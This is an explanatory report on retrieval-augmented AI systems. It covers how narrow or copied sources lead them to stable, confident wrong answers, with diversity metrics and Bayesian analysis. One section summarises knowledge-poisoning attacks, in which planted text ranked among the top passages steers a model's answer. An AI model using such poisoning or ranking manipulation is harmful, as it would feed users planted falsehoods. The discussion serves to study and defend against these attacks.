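# Source Diversity and Path-Dependent Confident Error in Retrieval-Augmented AI Systems

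## How retrieval-augmented systems form answers, and how they can be stably wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the input of a language model, which then writes the answer. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Companies use RAG for web-search assistants and for tools that answer questions about medical, legal or internal records, because it supplies facts too recent, private or obscure for the model to have learned in training.

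A retrieval-augmented system's answer depends on which documents it retrieves. If they all derive from one mistaken report, or if the first ones determine what the system looks up next, it can settle on a wrong answer and state it with high confidence. Source diversity covers both how varied the documents are and how independent they are, and a very varied set can still lack any independence.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. The system it describes joins a trained model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. The paper distinguishes the contents of the index from the model's parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and can state without any documents. Part of the appeal was that an editor can correct the index without retraining the model. But the system still uses parametric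 knowledge. On one standard question set, it correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

### One question, from query to answer

In an invented example, a user asks what year the Tarn Street footbridge opened. The right answer is 1913, but the town's tourist office once issued a press release with the last two digits swapped, giving 1931. Five web pages repeated the error: a newspaper story, a travel blog, an encyclopaedia entry, a hotel's page of nearby sights and a residents' petition to pull the bridge down. A sixth page, by an engineer who checked the council's building records, gives 1913 and notes the mistake.

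Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline modelled on those used in industry. We can follow the question about the bridge through it step by step.

1. A program cuts every document in the collection into chunks, here of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with some overlap between neighbours.
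2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same to the user's question, and the search component keeps the eight chunks whose lists lie closest.
3. A second model, the reranker, compares those eight with the question more carefully and passes on the best five.
4. The generator, a language model, receives the question and the five chunks and composes an answer with citations.

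Suppose the five copies of the press release rank first to fifth, three pages about other footbridges come next, and the engineer's page ranks ninth. It may rank that low only because it uses the phrase "first admitted the public" where the user typed "opened". The generator never receives the engineer's page, and it answers 1931 with five citations that all support that date.

Narrow cut-offs like this are normal. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) gives three to five chunks as a typical final selection. Lewis and colleagues had 21 million chunks in their index and used the top five or ten in training. Their formula shows what the cut-off does. The probability of an answer y to a question x is approximately

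p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top k documents z,

where the first factor is the weight that the search component gives a document and the second is the probability of the answer given that document. A document below rank k contributes nothing, however good it is, and no term in the sum registers whether two documents have a common source. Leung and colleagues' pipeline instead strings the passages together into a single input, but the cut-off works in the same way.

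A system's exposure is the set of documents it actually receives, not all the documents that exist or that a longer search could find. In the bridge example, the exposure includes only one of the two dates in the collection.

### Belief, confidence and calibration

In this report, a system's belief is the answer it gives or the probability it assigns to that answer, with no claim about inner states. Confidence can be stated (the output includes "90% sure"), computed (from the model's word probabilities, or from how often repeated answers agree) or merely apparent, as when an answer is given without qualification and with several citations. A confident error is a wrong answer with high confidence of any of these kinds.

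A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A system that gives every answer at 90% confidence and gets half of them right has an error of 0.4.

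Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured something close to this when four open models answered questions from retrieved Wikipedia passages. Averaged over four question sets, the calibration error ranged from about 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. In a controlled follow-up, they gave two of the models the right passage, either alone or with two others that supported a wrong answer. Stated confidence stayed about the same when the contradicting passages were added, but calibration got much worse. Adding two irrelevant passages raised confidence.

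All four models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the figures don't show how often the largest current systems make errors. Retrieval also doesn't always make models overconfident. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models were mostly under-confident when they had one helpful passage. Calibration worsened when none of the passages contained the answer, as is the case for a system that has received only the five copies.

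### When earlier documents determine later ones

A pipeline that searches once has no history. Two extensions give it one.

The first is the search agent. According to *ITER* (2026), early RAG systems retrieved once per question, and systems such as WebGPT and ReAct then made search a step that the model can repeat while it works on a problem. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes a loop in which the model first generates reasoning about what is still missing, then a search query. The search component returns passages, which are added to the existing input for the next turn. The loop ends when the model's output indicates that it has enough information.

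In the bridge case, the first passage might lead the agent to search next for "Tarn Street footbridge 1931 opening ceremony". Because that query contains the mistake, it matches the copies better than the original question did, and it matches the engineer's page less well. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a public research agent's searches diverge depending on how documents are ranked. Each pair of runs used the same question, documents and first query, and differed only in whether supporting or opposing documents ranked first. By the fourth round, 63.9% of the pairs had produced different queries and 75.0% had selected different sequences of documents.

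Different queries can still lead to the same answer. When they do not, the answer is path-dependent, meaning that it depends on which evidence came first even though the available evidence is the same. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) found this dependence in final answers as well as in queries.

The second extension is storage. An agent may keep notes within a single run, as in *TRACE* (2026), a system for searching digital archives whose structured memory has separate slots for prior findings, evidence gathered, gaps remaining and next steps. Once the agent has recorded "opened 1931" as a finding and removed the date from its list of gaps, it has little reason to search for the date again. Stored information can also outlast the run. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a way to train previously retrieved information into a small added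 memory, so that the model can reuse it without searching. A wrong date stored this way would remain after the web page it came from was corrected, at least until someone retrained the memory.

If the system's answers enter the collection or appear on web pages it later retrieves, they create a feedback loop, in which the system's output changes the evidence it receives. The answer "1931" then becomes a sixth copy.

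### Three causes of a stable wrong answer

Asking about the bridge again does not help, because the collection and the ranking have not changed. The system retrieves the same five pages and answers 1931 each time. Analysts of retrieval logs call it retrieval-state lock-in when the same empty or wrong material keeps coming back. The repeated answers agree because the input is repeated. Even without retrieval, agreement among samples from one model "supplies no independent witness", as Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The stable answer can have any of three causes, which look the same from outside but need different repairs.

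**The collection holds only one side.** If the engineer had never published, every page in the collection that mentions the date would give 1931, and neither better ranking nor a longer search could change that. Someone would have to add a document. This cause is easy to miss in testing because most tests take the collection as given. Leung and colleagues left faults in the collection out of their classification of errors. Xiao and colleagues compare what an agent opened with the average of a fixed pool of documents, and they state that the pool does not measure the truth. An agent whose reading exactly matched a one-sided pool would pass their audit and still be wrong.

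**The ranking returns one side only.** In the original example, the collection contains the correction, but it ranks ninth. Ranking failures in general are common. An automatic classifier attributed 229 of the 832 wrong answers in Leung and colleagues' English test to a search that missed the relevant chunk, and another 53 to a reranker that placed a chunk too low to reach the generator. The classifier agreed with human annotators on the faulty stage in only 57.8% of cases. Where they differed, it tended to attribute more errors to the generator. Of the 377 errors that people also labelled, people attributed 161 to retrieval and the classifier 127, so the share due to retrieval is more likely too low than too high. These errors involve missing information, though, so the counts don't measure how often copies crowd out a correction.

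An agent that rephrases its query may still retrieve the same passages. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes searches that returned a cluster of passages near the topic in the early rounds and kept returning them even when the agent worded its queries very differently.

**The system stops looking.** The agent answers before reaching a correction it could have found, perhaps on the second page of results. *DRNOISE* (2026) models research as a search that ends at some point, and distinguishes the records available to an agent from the refutations it has obtained and used before answering. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of shopping agents, all 50 failed runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on the hardest set ended on page 1 of 88, where the agent bought an acceptable product although the best one was further down the results. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a benchmark on which search agents trained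 by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

Agents can stop searching too soon, but they can also continue too long. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents kept querying a source after correctly judging its results useless, and that telling them how many useless results they had collected did not make them use that count to decide when to stop. In both cases, the decision to stop does not follow the evidence. Longer searches alone would fix only the premature stopping.

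An agent can also retrieve a page without opening it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), which tested agents that had been given a wrong hint, reports ten runs of the model Qwen3.5 that ended in the hinted answer. In two of them, the search never returned the page with the right answer. In five, it returned the page but the agent didn't open it, and in the other three the agent opened the page and still gave the hinted answer. Another model, Nemotron, adopted the hint in 21 runs, and the search returned the right page in none of them. The three Qwen3.5 runs in which the agent opened the right page don't fit any of the three causes, because the model had the evidence and gave it too little weight.

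This kind of error differs from fabrication, the best-known fault of language models, in which the output contains something that no document supports. If the model had answered "1926", a reader who checked the citations would have caught the error, but the citations do support "1931". Huang separates faithfulness to a source from factual correctness, and the answer about the bridge is faithful but false. Leung and colleagues' classifier attributed only 34 of the 832 errors to fabricated content. However, a failed search can lead to fabrication. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* also found that when no relevant passage came back, models improvised plausible answers from whatever they had.

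### Variety is not independence

The five pages about the bridge are diverse by most ordinary tests. No two have the same wording, and they include journalism, a blog, a reference work, advertising and a petition. They also differ in viewpoint, since the hotel recommends the bridge and the residents want it removed. But the date they give has a single origin, the press release. A claim's origin is the observation or original report from which it descends, and a set of documents can vary widely in wording, type and viewpoint without varying in origin. Documents with different origins can also be worded alike. Two surveyors who separately inspected the foundation stone might write near-identical sentences, and a filter for duplicate text would discard one of them.

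Agreement among sources is stronger evidence when they have separate origins. Suppose that a source has a 70% chance of giving the right year, and that 1913 and 1931 are the only candidates and equally likely at the outset. If five independent sources agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7 / 0.3)⁵, about 69 to 1, or a probability of 98.6%. If the five are copies of one source, the probability is still 70%. Now suppose the system also retrieves the engineer's page and, for simplicity, that this page is as reliable as the press release. Treating all six pages as independent gives 1931 a probability of about 97%, whereas counting the five copies as one source gives 50%. Treating dependent reports as independent evidence is called correlation neglect, and it can leave a system confident in the wrong year even with the correction in its input. Documents that share only some of their evidence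 fall between these cases, and their combined weight can be expressed as an effective number of sources.

Systems rarely have the information they need to count passages by origin. In the pipeline that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, each passage comes with its source, web address and date. The five pages would therefore come with five publishers and five addresses, but nothing to connect them to the tourist office. Huang makes the same point about retrieved copies that may derive from a single article, and adds that several accounts generated by a model may repeat one error from its training.

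### Control over the few sources

The tourist office made an honest mistake, but someone could plant a wrong date deliberately and get the same result, without access to the model or control over most of the collection. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) states that the planted text must appear among the top-ranked passages for the question. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) adds that the text must also lead the model to the answer the attacker wants. When the system retrieves five passages, controlling a handful can be enough, even in an index of millions.

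Control over the order of results can have the same effect without any planted text. *CAVEAT* observes that stopping after a few acceptable results is reasonable if the first results are a fair sample, but a site that decides what appears first can exploit this habit through ranking, recommendations or placement. Requiring the five passages to come from five different websites offers limited protection, since one author can publish on all five. Requiring five independent origins would be much harder for an attacker to get around, but also much harder for the defender to enforce, because the defender has to work out where each claim came from.

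## How the diversity of sources is defined and measured

The diversity of a system's sources depends on where one counts them. In the bridge example, the collection has two origins for the opening date, the tourist office's press release and the council's building records, but every page that reaches the generator derives from the press release. A researcher would therefore find two independent sources for the date in the collection but only one in the citations.

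A figure for source diversity must be reported with the stage it describes, which can be the documents available, the documents a search retrieves, the documents a system opens, or the documents it uses in its answer.

### From media audiences to machine readers

The idea of measuring what reaches the reader comes from research on media policy. Napoli (1999), in *Deconstructing the diversity principle*, divided diversity into source, content and exposure diversity. Earlier policy debates had mostly focused on supply, often on rules about who could own newspapers and broadcasters. Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018), in *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, use "exposure diversity" to mean the diversity of the content an audience selects, as opposed to everything on offer. The two can differ widely, and *Exposure diversity as a policy goal* (2012) refers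 to a growing body of research on the gap.

The distinction between potential and actual audiences has had legal consequences. In 2003 the US Federal Communications Commission tried to weigh media outlets by the audience they could reach, and the next year a federal appeals court rebuked it for neglecting the audience they actually reached (Napoli, 2011, *Diminished, Enduring, and Emergent Diversity Policy Concerns in an Evolving Media Environment*).

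Diversity serves a different purpose when the reader is a machine. Helberger and colleagues argue that the desirable level of diverse exposure depends on its purpose, and describe three democratic purposes: widening individual choice, supporting reasoned public debate, and making room for dissent and minority voices. Unlike these purposes, the question about the bridge has a correct answer to check against, so researchers can test whether more varied or more independent documents make a system right more often. The democratic purposes matter again when someone asks about a contested issue, since the generated answer may be all the person reads.

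Helberger and colleagues discuss when nudging people towards diverse content becomes manipulation. Intervening is also less of an ethical problem when an operator makes a model read an additional page, because this doesn't override anyone's taste.

Finally, exposure is easier to record for a search agent than for human readers. According to a 2005 UNESCO report quoted by Napoli, researchers could count web pages but could not judge how often people read them. The operator of a search agent can log every page that enters the model's input.

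### Four stages, and the gaps between them

*The Unified Framework of Media Diversity*, a review of research published between 1999 and 2018, recommends measuring diversity at several points along the information chain rather than only comparing supply with exposure. In a retrieval-augmented system, exposure covers the middle of the chain. For a pipeline that searches once, exposure consists of the chunks in the model's input. For a search agent, it consists of the titles and extracts returned by a search, plus the full pages the agent opens.

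Outsiders usually observe only the last stage, through citations. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) measures an "attribution gap", the number of relevant pages a model visited minus the number it cited. A page counts as visited if it appears in the search log the provider releases, but the paper notes that OpenAI appears to filter its logs more strictly than other providers do. About 7% of the citations from GPT-4o models pointed to pages missing from the logs, either because the provider had removed those entries or because the model had produced the citations from its training.

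A citation also does not prove that the document shaped the answer. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false variant and asked the question again. If the answer did not change to match, they concluded that the claim had come from the model's parametric knowledge rather than the passages. This was the case for 1.2% to 15.7% of citable claims, depending on the model. The usual automatic check, which uses a second model to assess whether the passage supports the claim, did no better than chance at finding these claims.

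*ProvenAI* (2026) estimates each document's influence by removing it and generating the answer again. This works well when each document contributes something different. But if the sources include five copies of one press release, removing any one leaves four others, and the answer does not change. Each copy appears to have no influence, although together they determine the answer. To measure their combined influence, an auditor would have to remove all the documents with a shared origin at once, which requires knowing the origins beforehand.

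### Counting sites and their shares

The simplest measure is the number of distinct sources. If a system receives ten passages from four websites, the count is 4 whether one site supplies seven passages and the others one each, or all four supply nearly equal numbers. The count therefore does not show whether one source dominates.

Shannon entropy takes the shares into account. If pᵢ is the share of passages from site i, then

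H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

If four sites have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy H is about 0.94. This value is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers often use exp(H), the number of equally represented sites that would have the same entropy. In this example, exp(H) is about 2.6.

The inverse Simpson index is

1 / Σ pᵢ².

The sum in the denominator is the probability that two passages drawn at random, with replacement, come from the same site. In the example it is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, so the index is about 1.9. Squaring gives more weight to large shares, so this index is more sensitive than the exponential of entropy to a dominant site and less sensitive to sites that appear once. All three figures would be 4 if the four sites had equal shares.

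*Scoring With the Engine* (2026) applied the inverse Simpson index to the websites that four AI search engines cited on one day. Copilot's citations were as diverse as if they had been spread equally across 43.6 websites, slightly more than Google's 42.5. But the average Copilot answer cited 4.2 websites, and the average Google answer cited 10.3. An engine can therefore cite many websites over a day but few in each answer. Because the error in an answer depends on the sites behind that answer, studies of confident error should calculate the index separately for each question.

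Many audits report the Gini index instead, which measures how unequal the shares are on a scale from 0 to nearly 1. It ignores how many sources there are. A system that took all ten passages from one website would have a Gini index of 0, the same as a system that took one passage from each of ten. In real data, a system can also use fewer sources than another but draw on them more evenly. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search engines cited an average of 3.4 domains per response, compared with 7.3 for traditional engines. The AI engines nevertheless had lower Gini indices, which means their citations were spread slightly more evenly across the domains they used.

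All of these figures depend on whether a source is defined as a page, a website or an owner. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that 24.4% of the citations from Wenxin, Baidu's AI assistant, went to domains that Baidu owns or is closely affiliated with. Counting by domain overstates diversity here because it treats these domains as separate sources. It can also understate diversity when many citations go to one large archive. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) lists 1,078 cited pages from PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers. Counting by domain treats them all as one source, even though the papers report many separate studies.

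For the same reason, neither the count of 4 nor the index of 1.9 measures how much independent evidence the ten passages contain. The passages have one origin if they all derive from a single report, but ten if the dominant site is an archive and each passage describes a different experiment.

### Measuring how different the texts are

Embeddings make it possible to compare passages without reference to their publishers. The similarity sᵢⱼ of two passages is usually the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, which is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. The mean pairwise distance of k passages is the average of 1 − sᵢⱼ over all pairs:

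D = 2 / (k(k − 1)) · Σ (1 − sᵢⱼ), summed over i < j.

Because D is an average, it does not grow with the amount of material. Two unrelated passages have a distance of 1, and so do ten mutually unrelated passages. Irrelevant passages raise D. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that requires two Wikipedia articles, one on the 1925 Birthday Honours and one on George V. Ordinary search returned the honours lists for 1925 and four other years. A method that penalises similarity replaced the four extra lists with articles on, among others, Edward VII and Julius Meinl V. The selection was more varied but still lacked the article on George V. Brouillette and colleagues call this spread without coverage.

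They also measure redundancy more simply, as the share of all pairs with a similarity above 0.95. This share is easy to compute but hard to compare across systems, because embedding models assign different similarities to the same pair and the number of near-identical pairs grows with the square of the number of copies.

The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number of documents. To calculate it, one arranges the similarities in a k × k table with ones on the diagonal, divides the table by k, and finds its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₖ. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares in the entropy formula:

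V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

V equals k if the k passages are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Suppose seven of ten passages are word-for-word copies of one another, and the other three are unrelated to them and to each other. The nonzero eigenvalues are then 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and V is 2.6. This is the same result as for the four websites, but it is calculated from the texts rather than their addresses.

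Rewording passages can change their Vendi score substantially. Five passages with a pairwise similarity of 0.95 score about 1.3, and rewording them until the similarity falls to 0.6 raises the score to about 2.9. The five pages about the bridge could easily be that dissimilar, despite their single origin. The two surveyors' near-identical sentences about the foundation stone would score close to 1, although the surveyors are independent witnesses. Brouillette and colleagues caution that the score counts geometrically distinct embeddings, not distinct pieces of evidence.

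### Coverage of subquestions and viewpoints

Coverage measures what the documents contain. A researcher lists the m subquestions that a full answer should address and calculates

C = (number of subquestions that at least one document answers) / m.

*Search for Coverage* (Ju, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Why are gas prices spiking?", with subquestions about the main factors behind prices, supply and demand, and taxes and regulation. One language model had written the subquestions, and Ju and colleagues used another to rate, from 0 to 5, how well each document answered them. They cite earlier evidence that ranking documents by relevance does little to improve coverage, which implies that the top documents may look different and still contain similar facts.

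A related measure, α-nDCG, scores a ranked list and gives less credit for repeated facts. A document receives (1 − α)ᶜ for each relevant fact it contains, where c is the number of higher-ranked documents that contain the same fact. With α = 0.5, the first document to contain a fact receives 1 for it, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25. The measure then reduces the credit for lower ranks and divides the total by the highest score that any ordering could achieve.

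The score depends heavily on what counts as a fact. If the relevant fact is "gives the opening year", the five copies of the press release already cover it, and the engineer's page, if it ranks sixth, earns only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, before the reduction for rank. The only correction is then scored as the most redundant page in the list. If "opened in 1931" and "opened in 1913" are separate facts, the engineer's page earns the full credit of 1. To detect one-sided evidence, a researcher has to list rival answers separately, which is possible only after learning that a rival answer exists.

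Researchers can apply the same formula to viewpoints by replacing the subquestions with a list of positions. The hotel and the residents would count as two viewpoints on the bridge. This measure is useful for asking whether the bridge should stay, but not for asking what year it opened.

### The effective number of correlated reports

None of the measures so far takes account of whether the reports err together. To include this, suppose that n reports each estimate a quantity, such as the length of the bridge, that their errors all have variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is

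(1/n²) · [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ² · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The first term in the square brackets comes from the individual errors and the second from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of reports. An average of m independent reports would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula in this way for yes-or-no votes, coded as 1 for an answer and 0 against it. The n reports count as n reports when r is 0 and as one when r is 1.

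Ten reports with r = 0.5 are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent reports, and a hundred are worth 1.98. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which here is 2, so no number of such reports is worth more than two independent ones. This limit exists because averaging more reports cancels out their individual errors but not the error they share. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived bounds of this kind for estimates with correlated errors and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

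The formula also helps explain what the inverse Simpson index measures. Suppose that the ten passages come from four origins in shares of 7, 1, 1 and 1, that copies repeat their origin's error exactly, and that errors from different origins are independent. Of the 45 pairs of passages, 21 have a correlation of 1 and the rest have a correlation of 0, so the average r is 0.467 and the effective number is 10 / 5.2, or about 1.9. This equals the inverse Simpson index calculated over origins instead of websites. It applies to a plain average of the passages, which gives the largest origin seven votes. A system that identified the origins and gave each one vote would have four independent reports. Correlation neglect therefore reduces the effective number from 4 to about 1.9.

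Most available measurements of r come from language models voting on the same items, not from documents. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could raise that number to at most about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent voters would have been right in 99.99% of such cases. *RoPoLL* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.49 between thirteen models' ratings on two datasets, close to the example above, and 0.71 on a third, which lowers the limit to about 1.4 votes.

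Models from different companies are not necessarily more independent than models from the same company. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between models from the same provider. Documents from different publishers are likewise not necessarily independent, though the correlations for models can't be assumed to hold for web pages.

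Several conditions limit what the effective number means:

- It describes the variance of an average, and does not predict how often a majority is right. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, three leading models had an effective number of 1.4 and a majority accuracy of 93.3%. A mixed group of eleven had an effective number of 3.8 and an accuracy of 91.5%, because many of its members were weaker.
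- It assumes errors of similar size. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula gives an exact ratio of variances for raw errors only when all the error variances are equal. One careful surveyor and five careless bloggers do not meet this condition.
- An average correlation can hide a small group that fails together. Hossain and colleagues found that the measured correlation can fall in such cases even as the majority becomes less reliable. Kohli checked for uneven correlations with a second estimate, the number of judges divided by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table. The result was 2.16, close to the formula's 2.18.

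In practice, r is hard to measure mainly because it is the correlation between sources' errors, not their answers. Two reliable sources often agree because both are right. Separating their errors from their correct answers requires questions with known answers, which Kohli had, as did Hossain and colleagues. For a new question about an obscure bridge, a system has to estimate dependence in some other way.

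### Estimating shared origin

One approach is to check, for each pair of documents, whether their evidence was gathered separately. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs a judge to group cited documents by "evidence root". Reposts, paraphrases and stories from one press release share a root. Separate interviews, experiments or datasets have different roots, and so does an analysis that adds its own verification to an original report. The documents pass if they come from at least two roots.

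Medical evidence needs a stricter rule. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) treats evidence as independent only if it comes from a different study, trial or group of participants. A secondary analysis of the same trial does not qualify, because an unrepresentative sample of patients would affect both papers. A new analysis of the same data can expose a mistake in calculation but not a fault in the data, so the choice between this rule and the looser one depends on which kind of error one wants to guard against.

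Judges of either kind need evidence of where a claim came from, and the most direct evidence is attributions and links. If the travel blog credits the newspaper and the newspaper credits the tourist office, a judge can follow the chain to a document that cites nothing earlier. But many pages cite no source, and some chains are circular, as when an encyclopaedia cites a newspaper that took the fact from the encyclopaedia. If a retrieval-augmented system wrote the page, some of its cited claims may have come from parametric knowledge instead, as Abbas and colleagues found, and the chain then leads to a document that was not the source.

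Publication times can help show whether pages copied from one another or share a source. A page cannot have copied from one that appeared later, and a burst of similar pages in the days after a press release suggests a common source. But the date on a web page often changes when someone edits the page. The earliest page in the collection may also not be the origin, because it and later pages may derive from an older document that is not online.

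Shared errors are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose that a source gives the right year 70% of the time and that its mistakes are spread evenly over 100 wrong years. Two independent sources would both be right with probability 0.49, and a source and its copy with probability 0.7, so a shared correct answer is only weak evidence of copying. Two independent sources would give the same wrong year with probability 100 × 0.003² = 0.0009, compared with 0.3 for a source and its copy. A shared wrong year therefore favours copying by more than 300 to 1. The ratio is much lower for mistakes that people easily make separately, such as swapping the last two digits of a year.

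This reasoning underlies research on truth discovery, which estimates from conflicting sources both what is true and which sources are reliable. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, describes how Dong and colleagues detect copying between websites from the false values they share and then give the copies less weight. She applies the idea to language models that answer the same questions and finds that it is circular. Detecting copies requires identifying false values, which, without an answer key, means comparing each value with the current estimate of the truth. When the copies are in the majority, they determine that estimate, so their shared mistake is treated as correct and they appear to share no errors. This is the case in the bridge example, where five pages give 1931 and one disagrees.

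Berti-Equille compares two ways to measure dependence between sources without estimating the truth. One uses known provenance, such as which base model each system runs on. The other counts how often two sources give the same answer, right or wrong, but this can make accurate sources look like copies, because they also agree with one another. In tests on 2,852 combinations of systems, discounting agreement helped when the largest correlated group was weaker than the other systems and hurt when it was the strongest. She found no statistic that could distinguish the two cases without labelled answers.

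Counting agreement also requires each source to answer many of the same questions. Thirteen language models can all take the same test, but a residents' petition and a hotel's list of sights may share only one claim, the year the bridge opened, which is too little to estimate how dependent they are in general.

Machine paraphrase removes some of the remaining traces of copying. Older copying often leaves identical sentences, which software finds easily, but a language model can rewrite a press release in many styles without repeating any long phrase or crediting the original. AI search already draws on machine-written pages. *Synthetic Sources?* lists five websites for which it classified every cited page as AI-generated, though automatic detectors make mistakes and an AI-generated page is not necessarily a paraphrase. The copied error may survive the rewriting, since a paraphrase of the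 press release would normally keep the year 1931. Recognising the error, however, again requires knowing the right year.

### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Does one publisher dominate? | Inverse Simpson index, over websites or owners | Retrieved or cited |
| Do near-copies take up the model's input? | Vendi score, or share of near-identical pairs | Received by the model |
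| Does the material address every part of the question? | Coverage of subquestions | Received by the model |
| Could a known rival answer have reached the system? | Coverage, with rival answers listed separately | Each stage in turn |
| How much should agreement raise confidence? | Number of origins, or effective number of sources | Used in the answer |

Only the last question concerns independence, and its measures are the hardest to calculate. When origins are uncertain, it is more honest to report a range than a single number. For the five pages that support 1931, someone who could not trace the press release would have to report between one and five origins. With the 70% reliability assumed earlier, that range corresponds to a probability between 70% and 98.6%.

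## Theory: why one learner with narrow sources becomes confident and wrong

Theorists usually study confident error with an idealised learner that follows Bayes' rule. The learner gives each hypothesis a probability. When it reads a new document, it multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how much more likely the document is under one than the other. If a page from a source that is right 70% of the time gives 1931 as the year the Tarn Street footbridge opened, the learner multiplies the odds in favour of 1931 by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3.

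This learner makes no arithmetic errors and has no preference for any answer, but it can still become confident in the wrong year. It may count copies as independent evidence, or have a wrong model of how its sources err. It may keep using a source because of an early success, or receive documents selected to fit its current answer. Language models do not follow Bayes' rule exactly, so the theory can't predict how often they fail, but it does show that better reasoning alone would not prevent these errors.

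### Counting copies as separate witnesses

The simplest mechanism is correlation neglect. In the bridge example, it turned five copies of a 70% source into 98.6% confidence. Over many questions of this kind, the learner would still be right 70% of the time, so its calibration error would be 0.286. Ten copies would raise its confidence to 99.98% without improving its accuracy.

Correlation neglect distorts only the learner's confidence when all the pages agree, but it can also change the answer when some disagree. Suppose that three independent pages, each as reliable as the press release, give 1913. A learner that counts the five pages repeating the press release as separate sources has five against three, which gives odds of (7/3)² for 1931, or a probability of about 84%. If it counts the press release once, it has one source against three, and the probability of 1913 is about 84%.

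The learner can avoid much of this error without identifying the copies. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that all the pages are copies of one source and a 90% probability that they are independent. If five pages agree, the probability of copying rises to 39%, because five copies always agree, while five independent sources of this quality agree only 17% of the time. The learner's confidence is then 87% instead of 98.6%.

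As more pages agree, the evidence of copying eventually outweighs the support they add. The learner's confidence peaks at about 88% with four unanimous pages and falls to 76% with ten, because ten independent sources that are each right 70% of the time would almost never all agree. A learner that ignores correlation in effect sets the probability of copying to zero, so no amount of agreement can raise it.

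### A wrong model of how sources err

Pages can also mislead when nobody has copied. Suppose the date on the bridge's foundation stone is so worn that 60% of visitors misread 1913 as 1931. Each visitor inspects the stone separately and then writes a web page. The learner assumes, as before, that 70% of pages give the right year.

The learner expects 70% of the pages it finds to give 1913 if that is the correct year, and 30% if the correct year is 1931. The actual share is 40%, so neither hypothesis describes the pages accurately, but 1931 fits them better.

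The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives "closer" an exact meaning. If p(x) is the actual probability of an observation x, and q(x) is its probability under a hypothesis, the divergence is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · ln [p(x) / q(x)].

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the two years, it is

- 1913: 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.192
- 1931: 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.3) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.7) ≈ 0.023

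Each page changes the log odds, and over many pages the average change approaches the difference between the two divergences, which here is 0.169 per page in favour of 1931. After 50 pages, 30 of which give 1931, the odds are about 4,800 to 1 for the wrong year. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved the general result that, as data accumulate, a Bayesian learner's probability concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the data, whether or not any of them is true.

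Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, prove a version for groups, in which the probability of every worse-fitting hypothesis falls exponentially. Their running example is a vaccine that gives clear but imperfect protection. Someone who expects an effective vaccine to keep almost every vaccinated person out of hospital will see some vaccinated patients there and conclude that the vaccine does not work. In the model, people revise such expectations only by talking to one another, so no amount of hospital data corrects them.

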